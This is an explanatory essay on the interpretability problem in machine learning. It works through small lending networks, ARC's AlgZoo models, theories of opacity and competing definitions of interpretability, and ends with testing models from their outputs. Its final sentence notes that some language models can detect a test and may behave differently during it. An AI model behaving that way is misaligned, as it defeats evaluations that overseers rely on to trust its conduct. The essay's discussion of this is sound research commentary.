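# The interpretability problem in machine learning: whether people can understand a trained system

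## What the interpretability problem is

The interpretability problem in machine learning is the question of whether people can understand a trained system and, if so, in what sense and how far. Machine learning gets a computer to perform a task by fitting a calculation to examples, instead of having a programmer write out instructions. Systems made this way now screen loan applications, suggest diagnoses, and write prose and software. Their makers can read every number in such a system and still be unable to explain why it gave one answer rather than another.

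*Interpretability* is the degree to which people can understand a trained system. A system is *opaque* to anyone who cannot understand it, whatever the cause. A *black box* is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they either cannot see or cannot understand.

### Written programs and trained models

Suppose a lender wants a computer to sort applicants. A programmer could write the rule directly: lend if the applicant has a steady job and either savings or an earlier loan that they repaid. When a rejected applicant asks why, anyone who reads code can point to the line responsible, and whoever wrote it presumably had a reason. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote that feature. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and the essay argues that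 the behavior of the models Anthropic sells can't be explained this way.

To train a system instead, the lender gathers records of past borrowers, including whether each one repaid. An engineer picks the general form of a calculation but leaves certain numbers in it open. These *parameters*, also called weights, start out more or less random. The training procedure runs the calculation on a record and compares the output with what the borrower did. It then works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each parameter would have reduced the error, and moves the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this for every record, often going through the whole collection many times. The engineer chooses the data, the form of the calculation and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the final values of the parameters. Amodei borrows a phrase from a colleague, Chris Olah, to describe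 such systems as "grown more than they are built".

Today the calculation is usually done by a neural network. A *neuron* is a unit that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes one number on. In many networks it passes on zero whenever the total is negative. The number a neuron produces on a particular input is its *activation*. Neurons are arranged in layers, and those between the inputs and the output are called *hidden* neurons, a term that refers only to their position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard description of a network that processes images, in which early layers might detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into patterns such as faces.

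Somebody wrote each line of a handwritten program, but the weights of a trained model never had an author who could have explained them. This difference is easy to overstate, because old programs fill up with makeshift fixes that few people understand, and businesses still run code in COBOL, a language from the 1950s, while the last generation of COBOL programmers retires.

### A network small enough to check by hand

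Here is a neural network for the same lender. It has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: savings, steady job, repaid loan. It has two hidden neurons:

First neuron = (2 × savings) + (1 × job) − (1 × repaid loan)

Second neuron = −(1 × savings) + (1 × job) + (2 × repaid loan)

A negative total becomes zero. The score is the sum of the two activations minus 2.5, and the output is "lend" if the score is above zero. An applicant with savings and a job but no repaid loan gives 2 + 1 = 3 on the first neuron and −1 + 1 = 0 on the second. The score is 3 + 0 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the lender lends. Only eight kinds of applicant are possible:

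| Savings | Job | Repaid loan | First neuron | Second neuron | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | lend |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | lend |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | lend |

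Anyone can check all of it by hand. The last column exactly matches the programmer's rule, which requires a steady job and either savings or a repaid loan.

It is hard to say what the first hidden neuron stands for. Its activation is 2 for an applicant who has only savings and also for one who has all three. It is 1 for an applicant who has only a job and also for one who has everything except a job. Neither "financial cushion" nor "reliability" fits this pattern. One can describe the neuron as twice the savings plus the job minus the repaid loan, but that only repeats the weights.

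An inspector who looked at this neuron alone might also wrongly report that the lender holds repayment against people, because the neuron's weight on a repaid loan is −1. The second neuron always makes up the difference, so a repaid loan never lowers the score in any row.

The network's behaviour doesn't settle the question either. A network with two other hidden neurons gives the same eight answers. One neuron computes savings + job − 1 and the other job + repaid loan − 1, again with negatives set to zero, and the network lends if their sum is above 0.5. These neurons have plain names, "has savings and a job" and "has a job and a repaid loan". Training could end at either network or at many others, because the measure of error depends only on the outputs, not on whether a neuron has a name.

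So a reader with complete access to the first network can understand it in one sense, by being able to predict every output, and still lack another kind of understanding. The word "interpretable" covers both kinds and more, as Zachary Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

The reader can predict every output here only because the table has eight rows. A table for thirty yes-or-no questions would need more than a billion rows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose models have billions or trillions of parameters and spread information across many neurons, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input led to a given output.

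A lender can give an applicant a reason for a decision even when the network that made it is unreadable. For the applicant with savings and a repaid loan but no job, the lender can try changing the inputs and find that a job would have turned "refuse" into "lend". The letter can then give the lack of a steady job as the reason. This is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of a model's output that somebody produces after training, separately from the computation that made the output. In this case the explanation is true, the applicant can act on it, and the lender didn't need to examine the hidden neurons to produce it. When a model is too large to tabulate, it is much harder to establish whether such an explanation matches what the model computed.

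### The same difficulty in networks that came from training

The lending network's weights were chosen to make a point, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has had the same problem with models that were actually trained. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a public collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The family that ARC has studied longest performs the simple task of finding the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

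ARC counts a model as explained only if a researcher can derive its accuracy from the weights, without running the model on sample inputs and counting the mistakes. ARC did this for a model with two input numbers, two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. The difference between the model's two output scores is a piecewise linear function of the inputs with six pieces, and ARC analyzed each piece. The model is always right in four of them. In the other two, the coefficients of the two inputs differ by about one part in two thousand, so the model makes mistakes only when the inputs are almost equal. This analysis predicts about one error in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

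Going through the pieces one by one becomes impractical soon after that, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. ARC believes it more or less understands a model with 32 parameters. The next model it worked on seriously has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could explain what several of its neurons do (one roughly stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent), but most of the others are too densely connected to explain this way. Readers also tried to explain the model in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that disabling almost any neuron badly hurt the accuracy, and later posted a detailed partial explanation, but doubted that it met ARC's requirements.

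Many people would accept a looser standard of understanding than ARC's, and by such a standard ARC already understands a fair part of the 432-parameter model. Every weight is public and the whole model would fit on a page, so lack of access doesn't explain what ARC has yet to understand.

Large companies once aimed at something like full understanding of models many millions of times bigger. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more directly practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar turn at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

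### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why a person may fail to understand a machine learning system. The first is secrecy by a company or state, perhaps to protect a trade advantage, stop people gaming the system, or avoid scrutiny. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between how these systems reach their answers, by optimising a great many quantities at once, and the scale and style of human reasoning.

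Separating these causes matters because their remedies differ. Disclosure laws address secrecy and education addresses lack of skill, but neither does much about the mismatch. Anyone who worked through the lending table had all the numbers and knew enough arithmetic, but still had no name for what the first hidden neuron represented.

Burrell's example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise an 8 or a 7 might mention loops, bars and diagonal strokes. Burrell displayed the weights of the hidden neurons as images and found that the network did not break the task down this way.

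Burrell also remarked that systems which teams build from many components are opaque even to the programmers who work on them, as is true of large software in general. On Burrell's account, machine learning adds a difficulty beyond the amount of code and the number of links between modules, because training on the data changes the logic by which the system decides. The code may be short and clear, and the data, though vast, may be open to inspection, but reading the code more carefully will not recover that logic. Burrell argues from a couple of worked examples, which establish that this difficulty is a separate problem but do not measure how severe it is in any given system.

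*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) divides the causes more finely, into eight. It keeps secrecy and lack of skill, and adds missing tools, a shortage of time, money or computing power, dependence on colleagues whose work one cannot check, and knowledge that an organisation has lost. It replaces Burrell's mismatch with two causes, complexity and what it calls foreign representation. Sometimes a network has learned a familiar concept, such as a tree, but spreads it over many neurons, and the remedy is to map the pattern back to the concept. In other cases the pattern means nothing to people, who may have to invent a new concept or accept an approximation.

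Mann and colleagues suggest a rough order for diagnosing why a system is opaque. An investigator first asks whether someone is concealing the system, then whether the relevant experts understand it. If they do, any remaining opacity probably arises because laypeople lack the skills, knowledge or tools to understand it. The scheme synthesizes earlier writing, and Mann and colleagues say that practitioners still need to test it.

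In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Joshua Kroll argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable pieces of technology, which people build or operate for a specific purpose and subject to choices and assumptions. That seems right about the lender. An outsider could learn why it automated the decision, which records it used and what it counted as an error. But the outsider could know all this without knowing what the first hidden neuron stands for, and whether that matters depends on who is asking.

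### Who needs to understand

In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue that anyone asking whether a system is interpretable should specify to whom. They distinguish six roles, of which one person may have several: creating the system, operating it, using it to make decisions, being affected by those decisions, having one's data used to train it, and examining it.

In the loan case, the developer wants to improve the system, so has reason to look inside it. The employee at the counter needs to know which information to enter and what to tell the customer. Senior staff, who set the policy, want to know that it leads to good decisions. The applicant wants to know what to change, or on what grounds to object. A regulator has to consider outputs the system might produce when checking it before release, and outputs it has already produced when investigating a complaint.

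Past borrowers, whose records were used to train the network, have a different worry. If one of them asks the lender to delete their data and it does, the network will still behave exactly as before, because its weights don't change until someone retrains it.

These interests can conflict. An applicant who understands the system well may be able to game it, which gives the lender a reason to explain less. The roles are also sometimes unclear. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed over whether the doctor or the patient is the decision-maker when a system recommends a treatment. They based their scheme on earlier writing and discussions of many scenarios, not on experiments with people, but it hardly takes an experiment to show that people in different roles need different explanations. The eight-row table tells the loan applicant all they could want to know, but it would be much less useful to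 a developer who must change the network without breaking it.

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to study how well people can understand trained systems, and they measure different things. Conceptual arguments like Burrell's can separate the causes of opacity but can't show how common each one is. Theorems establish limits on what explanations can achieve, under assumptions that real models may not meet. Comparisons of simple and complex models on the same task show how much accuracy, if any, people lose by choosing the one they can understand. Some tests check whether an explanation matches the model's computation, while experiments with people check whether it helps them predict an output or catch a mistake. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other. Researchers also change activations inside networks and record the effect on the output, usually for one behaviour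 at a time. Investigations of released models start from something the model did and work back towards a cause. Studies of systems that many teams have assembled from reused models and code are relevant to Burrell's remark about insiders, because even a system's own engineers may not understand it.

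## What "interpretable" can mean

Whether the small lending network is interpretable depends on what the word means, and researchers often use it without defining it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) reviewed the literature and concluded that there is no agreed definition, not even an unwritten one, and that many claims about which models are interpretable therefore only look scientific. Papers gave different reasons for wanting interpretability and different accounts of what provides it, and some of them conflicted.

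### What people want it for

An engineer needs only a trained model's outputs and the right answers to grade it in the usual way. Anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something the grade doesn't measure. For example, an employer who uses hiring software wants productive staff but also lawful and ethical decisions, and nobody knows how to express "ethical" as a quantity for training to maximise. Lipton sorted the reasons people give for wanting interpretability into five aims.

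The most common reason for wanting an interpretable model is trust. If trust only means confidence that a model will be accurate, a good test record is enough, without looking inside the model. But a police force might trust a model's crime forecasts to be accurate and still worry that they repeat the racial bias in past records, sending more officers to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. Trust can also mean a willingness to leave the model unsupervised, and then it matters which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. Somebody should probably keep supervising a model that fails on cases a person would get right, but supervision gains nothing if the model fails only where people fail too.

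Another aim is to learn about causes. Medical researchers hope that a model will suggest what causes a disease, but training only finds associations, and an unrecorded factor may cause both of the associated variables. Researchers still need experiments to test any cause that an interpretation suggests.

People also want to know whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. This matched the records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. The later magazine edition of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* adds a simpler case. If the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, a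 model may learn to call every orange object a basketball, and it will still score well on new photographs from the same source.

The fourth aim is to get more information from the model than its output alone. A doctor may find a diagnosis more useful if it comes with several similar past cases. Lipton compares this to a student who asks a supervisor where to submit a paper. Even if the supervisor names a good conference, the name alone gives the student nothing to combine with what they already know.

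The last aim is fair decisions. Courts use software to predict who will reoffend, and an accuracy figure gives little assurance that the predictions don't discriminate by race. To let people contest a decision, an explanation must make claims that someone could show to be false, and there must be a way to change the decision if they do. The lender's letter in the earlier example meets at least the first requirement, since an applicant could disprove "no steady job" with an employment contract.

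A method can serve one of these aims and not another. For example, similar past cases can inform a doctor without establishing what causes the disease.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton divides the methods into those that make the model itself transparent and those that explain its outputs afterwards. Transparency comes in three kinds.

*Simulatability* concerns the whole model. A person should be able to take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective but thinks the limits of human cognition keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude. That range is wide, since three orders of magnitude separate one minute from two working days, but it still excludes the largest models. At ten seconds per multiplication, using each of a billion parameters once would take a person more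 than three centuries.

"Interpretable" is ambiguous for models such as decision trees, in which the answer to each question determines the next. A tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can have over a million endpoints, but any one applicant passes through only twenty questions. A person could easily follow the tree for that applicant without understanding the whole tree.

*Decomposability* concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive meaning, as a question in a medical decision tree does if it asks whether diastolic blood pressure is over 150. The meaning of a weight can be less secure than it looks, though. Lipton points out that the weight linking vaccination to flu may be positive or negative depending on which other inputs the model has. Some invented figures show how:

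| Group | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Unvaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups, but a linear model without age as an input would give vaccination a positive weight, because most of the vaccinated people are old and old people are at higher risk. With age included, the weight would be negative. Someone who read the first model's weight as the effect of the vaccine would wrongly conclude that vaccination raises the risk.

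*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For some kinds of model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even on new data. Deep neural networks work well in practice but have no such guarantee. Lipton remarks that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

### Three models for one lender

Suppose the lender is choosing between three models. The first is linear, with five inputs:

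Score = (2 × thousands saved) + (3 × years in job) + (5 × loans repaid) − (6 × payments missed) − (4 × thousands owed)

It approves a loan if the score is above 10. An applicant with 4,000 saved, three years in a job, one repaid loan, one missed payment and 1,000 owed scores 8 + 9 + 5 − 6 − 4 = 12, and gets the loan. The second model has the same form but takes 5,000 inputs, each the amount the applicant spent at a particular shop last year. The third is the small neural network from the previous section, with three yes-or-no inputs and two hidden neurons.

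Simulatability depends on how long a person would take to work through a model's calculations. If each multiplication and addition takes ten seconds, the five-input model takes under a minute, the network takes slightly over a minute, and the 5,000-input model takes almost fourteen hours.

The five-input model does well under decomposability because it is clear that each missed payment subtracts six points. The 5,000-input model also does well, since each weight has an obvious meaning, though reading them all is tedious. That model would fail if its inputs were heavily processed quantities, such as the ratio of the logarithms of two spending averages. Lipton observes that linear models often need inputs like these to match deep networks, which can work from nearly raw data. The small network fails because nobody can say what its first hidden neuron stands for. But the alternative network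 described earlier would pass because its hidden neurons have plain names, so one has to judge decomposability from the particular weights rather than the type of model.

To illustrate algorithmic transparency, suppose training minimises the squared error. For a linear model, the error plotted against the weights is then shaped like a bowl, and a sound training procedure ends at the bottom. With 5,000 inputs, the bowl has a single lowest point only if the lender has enough varied records (at least one per weight) or penalises large weights. Training the network could produce either of the two versions just mentioned, or another one.

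| | Linear, 5 inputs | Linear, 5,000 inputs | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes, under a minute | No, about 14 hours | Yes, about a minute |
| Decomposability | Yes | Yes, if each input has a plain meaning | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | Yes, with enough records or a penalty | No |

The network does better than the larger linear model in the first row and worse in the other two, so the common claim that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks is true or false depending on the row. The five-input model does at least as well as the others in every row, but it may predict repayment less accurately. How often simpler models are less accurate is an empirical question, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they often lose no accuracy.

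### Explanations after the fact

Post-hoc explanations leave the model as it is, so nobody has to give up accuracy to get one. Lipton describes four common forms.

Some explanations of a model's decisions are text. In one project, a first model learned to choose actions, and a second learned to produce the explanations that human players had given for their own actions. The second model's explanations could sound plausible, but its training did not ensure that they described the first model's decisions faithfully.

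Some explanations are pictures. Researchers altered an image step by step to increase the activations of chosen neurons in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over the image, probably because the training images included so many animals.

Local explanations deal with one input at a time. A saliency map highlights the pixels that would most affect the output if changed, though moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. Another method fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around one input. Methods like these, which score how much each part of the input contributes to the output, are called *feature attribution*.

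The last form is explanation by example. The software finds earlier cases that produced similar activations in the model's hidden neurons, so a doctor can see which other tumours the model represents in a similar way to the new one.

Lipton says that if humans are interpretable, it is in this post-hoc sense, but post-hoc explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have credited decisions to applicants' "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguised racial or gender discrimination. A developer who tunes explanations until users like them could produce misleading ones on a large scale, perhaps unintentionally. Lipton therefore asks anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its purpose and give evidence that it works.

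### Testing with people or without them

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system "in understandable terms to a human". They don't define "understandable", and they acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. They propose using experiments to settle what their definition leaves open.

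Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think every system needs explaining. Machines sort letters by postal code and steer aircraft away from collisions, and hardly anyone demands reasons for each output, because mistakes do little harm or because engineers have studied the problem long enough to trust the results. Explanations are needed when people can't fully specify what they want, a problem Doshi-Velez and Kim call *incompleteness* and distinguish from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but a lender who wants fair decisions can't list every form of unfairness in advance. Explanations give people a chance to notice what they left out, as when a clinic trains a system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment.

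The most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels of evaluation tests real users on the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the system's help, and researchers measure whether the diagnoses improve. For software that gives homework hints, they measure how well students do on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim want such studies to include explanations written by people as a baseline. That seems wise, since an explanation can be better than none and still be poor.

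The next level still uses human subjects but gives them a simpler task, so lay volunteers can replace experts. A researcher might show volunteers an explanation and a new input and ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not it is correct. Or the researcher might show them a rejected application and ask what would have to change for the model to accept it.

At the third level, the researcher measures a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of inputs, instead of testing people. The lender's five-input model scores far better on number of inputs than the 5,000-input one. But a proxy is only worth using if earlier experiments have shown that people understand models that do well on it. Proxies also can't settle some comparisons, such as whether a model that uses few inputs is easier to follow than one that compares each case with a few stored examples.

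To connect the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks as rows and methods as columns, where each cell records how well the method served the task. One cell might record how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. If enough cells were filled, statistical analysis could suggest which features of a task matter, perhaps the time available or the user's expertise. Filling the table would be expensive because every cell requires an experiment in a real application. Without something like it, researchers can use the three levels to decide how to collect evidence, but they can't tell which proxy to trust for which task.

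### Separating explanation from understanding

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning and doubts that the field should look for one. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) try to define it precisely, and begin by denying that neural networks are hard to explain.

Erasmus and colleagues rely on four theories of explanation that philosophers of science have developed since the 1940s. According to the oldest, we explain an event by deducing it from a law and the facts of the case. For example, a steel ball moved across the table because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and somebody brought a magnet near. More detailed laws and facts make the deduction longer and harder to follow, but it is still a deduction, and so still an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues argue that explanations by statistical laws, causal processes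 or mechanisms also remain explanations when they become more complex.

Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms, a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers, and in tests it matched expert assessments 77% of the time across four grades. To explain why it graded one image as dense, one can list the weights, the connections, the value of every pixel, and the rule that the image goes to the most probable grade, which together determine the result. A radiologist would learn nothing useful from these millions of numbers, but they still count the list as an explanation. Complexity makes an explanation harder to understand, and how well it is understood depends partly on the person.

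On their account, to interpret an explanation is to turn it into another that is easier to understand. One way is to cover fewer cases. If a network has learned to output the absolute value of a number, one can say that for positive inputs the output equals the input. Another is to substitute a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's. A third is to restate the explanation exactly in a more familiar form. The programmer's rule does this for the small lending network, since it agrees with all eight rows and is easier to follow than two weighted sums. Large networks can seldom be restated so neatly. Researchers can train a decision tree to copy one, but if the network is useful, the tree tends to be very large, and cutting it down makes it less accurate.

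This distinction matters less than it first appears to. People who demand explainable medical software presumably want an explanation they can follow, and Erasmus and colleagues would give them one but call it something else. The distinction does clarify some disagreements, though. Erasmus and colleagues are content to explain a network's accuracy by citing its training procedure and data, whereas ARC, in its work on tiny models, accepts only an explanation derived from the weights.

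Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that they leave open what makes one explanation more understandable than another. Anyone applying their account must first decide which features of an explanation produce understanding. Otherwise, they cannot assess whether an interpretation has succeeded.

### Two stricter definitions from 2026

Physicists also tend to use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) ties interpretability to a model's form and explainability to its scientific content. A model is interpretable if a person can understand, or at least approximate, how it gets from inputs to outputs. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1 instead of 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹, because the formula would have the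 same form. A model is explainable if the person can also connect it to existing knowledge of the subject.

Astronomers have formulas for the density of dark matter at each distance from a halo's centre. They understand how each parameter changes the density curve but can't explain why the curve has that shape, so the formulas are interpretable without being fully explainable. Gambhir and colleagues also imagine software that fits a formula to gravitational data and returns Newton's potential with an extra term proportional to 1/r³. Newton could have read that formula as easily as anyone today, but he wouldn't have known whether the software was wrong or his theory was incomplete. General relativity later predicted a term of that form.

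Erasmus and colleagues hold that every neural network is explainable, and that interpretation improves an explanation we already have. Gambhir and colleagues reverse this order, saying that nobody can explain a model without first interpreting at least part of it. They call deep networks barely interpretable.

Their definition also covers more than a model's form. They add that a full understanding of a model's structure depends on access, published code and documentation, and they rank proprietary models last because users can't see the function at all. A secret five-input formula would therefore rank below a published network with a billion parameters. This puts secrecy and complexity, which Burrell had carefully separated, back on one scale. Gambhir and colleagues don't specify how good an approximation a person must be able to make. They describe their ranking as subjective and leave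 open whether these are good definitions.

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, start from the reader instead. They define interpretability relative to a "target entity", which may be an expert, a group of people or another AI system. Different assumptions about the reader give different theories of interpretability, much as different postulates give different geometries. The theory they work out is for a reader with a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each one applies, and a limited capacity for calculation. It has three conditions:

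- **Shared concepts.** If a change to a picture makes an apple larger in the reader's judgement, the model's score for "size" must rise too. It doesn't matter by how much.
- **Nothing but concepts.** The output may depend only on the shared concepts. If the model identifies apples by size and roundness, a new background must not affect the answer. In symbols, let c(z) be the concept scores for an input z, f(z) the output, and g any change to the input. Whenever c(g·z) = c(z), it must be true that f(g·z) = f(z).
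- **Manageable combinations.** The model may combine concepts only in ways the reader can reason about. For a reader who can handle straight lines, the output at c must equal the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side: f(c) = ½[f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]. The function f(c) = c passes. The function f(c) = c² fails, because the average comes to c² + δ².

These conditions are precise enough to test. To test the first, Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image with more and more red and checked how three models that handle both images and text ranked each pair. The models mostly disagreed and often got the order wrong. With two of them, the answer could change when the two images swapped places.

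Surprisingly, Barbiero and colleagues mark logistic regression, a standard linear model for yes-or-no outcomes, as failing all three conditions, because nothing in it guarantees that its inputs are concepts the reader shares. Gambhir and colleagues, by contrast, count simple linear models as interpretable. The guarantee is easy to supply for the lender's five-input model, since lender and applicant presumably agree on what a missed payment is, but it would be much harder to supply for a linear model whose inputs were pixels.

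A weakness of the straight-line test is that it sets no limit on size. Barbiero and colleagues say that no human could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions, but the test doesn't exclude one that long. A linear model with 5,000 concepts satisfies it as completely as one with five, so someone has to add a limit and decide where to set it. The problem also arises in practice. Steerling-8B is a language model built around named concepts, about 33,000 of them learned from labels. Barbiero and colleagues found that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of these, which they concede is still too many for a person to inspect easily.

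Once researchers have specified the reader, the vocabulary and the permitted formulas, they can calculate whether a model qualifies without recruiting volunteers. Barbiero and colleagues leave the choice of those assumptions to user studies, and they consider it unclear whether their three conditions cover everything interpretability requires.

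## Whether understanding is the right thing to demand

If people can't agree on what makes a model interpretable, one response is to stop demanding interpretability. Maya Krishnan comes close to recommending this in *Against Interpretability* (2020), which challenges the common belief that machine learning has a "black box problem."

Krishnan first argues that anyone who defines interpretability as a technical property, such as using few inputs, has to show that models with this property are interpretable. To show that, they would need to know what interpretability is. The usual answer is that a model is interpretable if people can understand it, but this leaves open what it means to understand an algorithm.

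It is also unclear what people are supposed to understand. In a summary of the paper, Pedeferri (2021) lists three candidates: the prediction, the inner workings that produced it, and the justification for it. Krishnan points out that describing the inner workings does not necessarily provide the justification. If you ask someone why they gave an answer and they describe how their neurons are firing, the description may be true but not what you asked for. Similarly, a trace of a neural network's activations can show how it produced a prediction without justifying that prediction.

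Krishnan then argues that people want interpretability mostly as a means to something else. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, list the ends Krishnan names: justifying the use of a model, dealing with bias and discrimination, and combining a model's judgement with a person's. We can describe each without the word "interpretable", so Krishnan thinks we should pursue them directly where possible. Calling opacity "the problem" confuses the problem with one possible solution and discourages people from looking for other solutions. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

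### Checking a loan model from its outputs

Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's model discriminates against women. Demanding an interpretable model would not help the regulator much, because a model can be readable and still unfair. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a hypothetical rule for allocating donated organs that is simple, transparent and fair, except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive a red sports car. Anyone who reads the rule will see the flaw, but these drivers are no better off until somebody changes it.

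A regulator could examine a model's outputs instead of demanding to understand the model. In 2019 the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's credit card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's (TechTalks, *The dangers of trusting black-box machine learning*, 2020). The gap was a good reason to investigate, but it didn't prove sex discrimination, because two people can differ in many other ways. New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

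A better check compares many applicants with similar records. These figures are invented:

| Record | Men | Approved | Women | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 700 | 630 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Some missed payments | 300 | 90 (30%) | 600 | 120 (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 720 (72%) | 1,000 | 440 (44%) |

The overall gap is 28 percentage points, partly because more of the women have missed payments. If the women had the same mix of records as the men, and the model still approved them at the rates in the table, it would approve 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62% of them. So the regulator can tell, without examining the model's weights, that the difference in records accounts for 18 points and that the lender has to explain the other 10.

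The regulator could also change "female" to "male" on each application and run the model again. This would catch a model that uses sex directly. If the model has no input for sex but infers it from spending at particular shops, this test would miss it, but the table would still show the gap.

Some of the remaining 10 points might disappear if the regulator also compared people with similar incomes. Somebody would then have to decide whether counting income is fair, and they couldn't determine that from the weights either.

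Krishnan's advice to pursue the end directly works well here. The complaint about vagueness is less persuasive. A regulator who asks for a list of the inputs, and how far each one can move the score, is asking for something definite, and Barbiero and colleagues' conditions are more precise still. It is still hard to know whether a precise definition is the right one, because that depends on its purpose, which Krishnan wanted to consider first.

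Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They reply that understanding may be worth having for its own sake, and that even if it is only a means, it may be an all-purpose one, like money. I give the most weight to the comparison with money. Once the regulator has found the gap, it will want to know which inputs cause it, and the lender will want to remove it without opening another. One could design a separate test for each question, but someone who understood the model could answer them all, along with some that nobody had thought to ask. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued for explanations on the grounds that people often can't list everything they want in advance, and so can't pursue all of it directly.

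### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors face the same choice between evidence and understanding. Early designers of medical software wanted it to explain how each recommendation followed from the causes of disease and the principles of treatment. *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (London, 2019) argues that this is too much to demand of machine learning, because doctors often can't justify their own recommendations that way. They use treatments on good evidence that the treatments work, sometimes long before anyone knows how.

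Babic and colleagues, drawing on London, note that people have relied on paracetamol for decades although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust medicines because of clinical trials, and because they believe the agencies that approve them care about patients' safety. On this view, a hospital should judge a diagnostic model by how well it does in properly designed tests, and treat an explanation of how it works as a bonus.

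Beisbart and Räz describe a related argument by Emily Sullivan. In a case study of a network that identifies melanoma, she argues that scientists can learn about the disease from a model they understand poorly. In her view, they are limited by uncertainty about how the model relates to real tumours, and they can reduce that uncertainty with evidence from outside the model.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on how far test results carry over to new cases. A tablet contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model may have to work with different scanners, patients and record-keeping. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it undermines confidence that they will work beyond the cases they were tested on, or makes it harder for clinicians to make good decisions with them. The pneumonia model described earlier shows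 the danger, because tests against the hospital's records would have confirmed its low risk scores for patients with asthma.

Even a test that finds no problem leaves some room for error. Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 loan applications at random, changes the applicant's sex on each, and finds that no decision changes. If the true proportion of decisions that would change is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls below 5% when *p* is above about 0.001, so the auditor can be fairly confident that sex alters fewer than one decision in a thousand. Among a million applicants, that could still be nearly a thousand people. The calculation also assumes that future applicants resemble the sample, so it gives no assurance if the lender expands to another country.

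Relying on tests also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in any other case. That is reasonable for a loan model that receives the same form either way, but some language models can detect a test and may behave differently during it.

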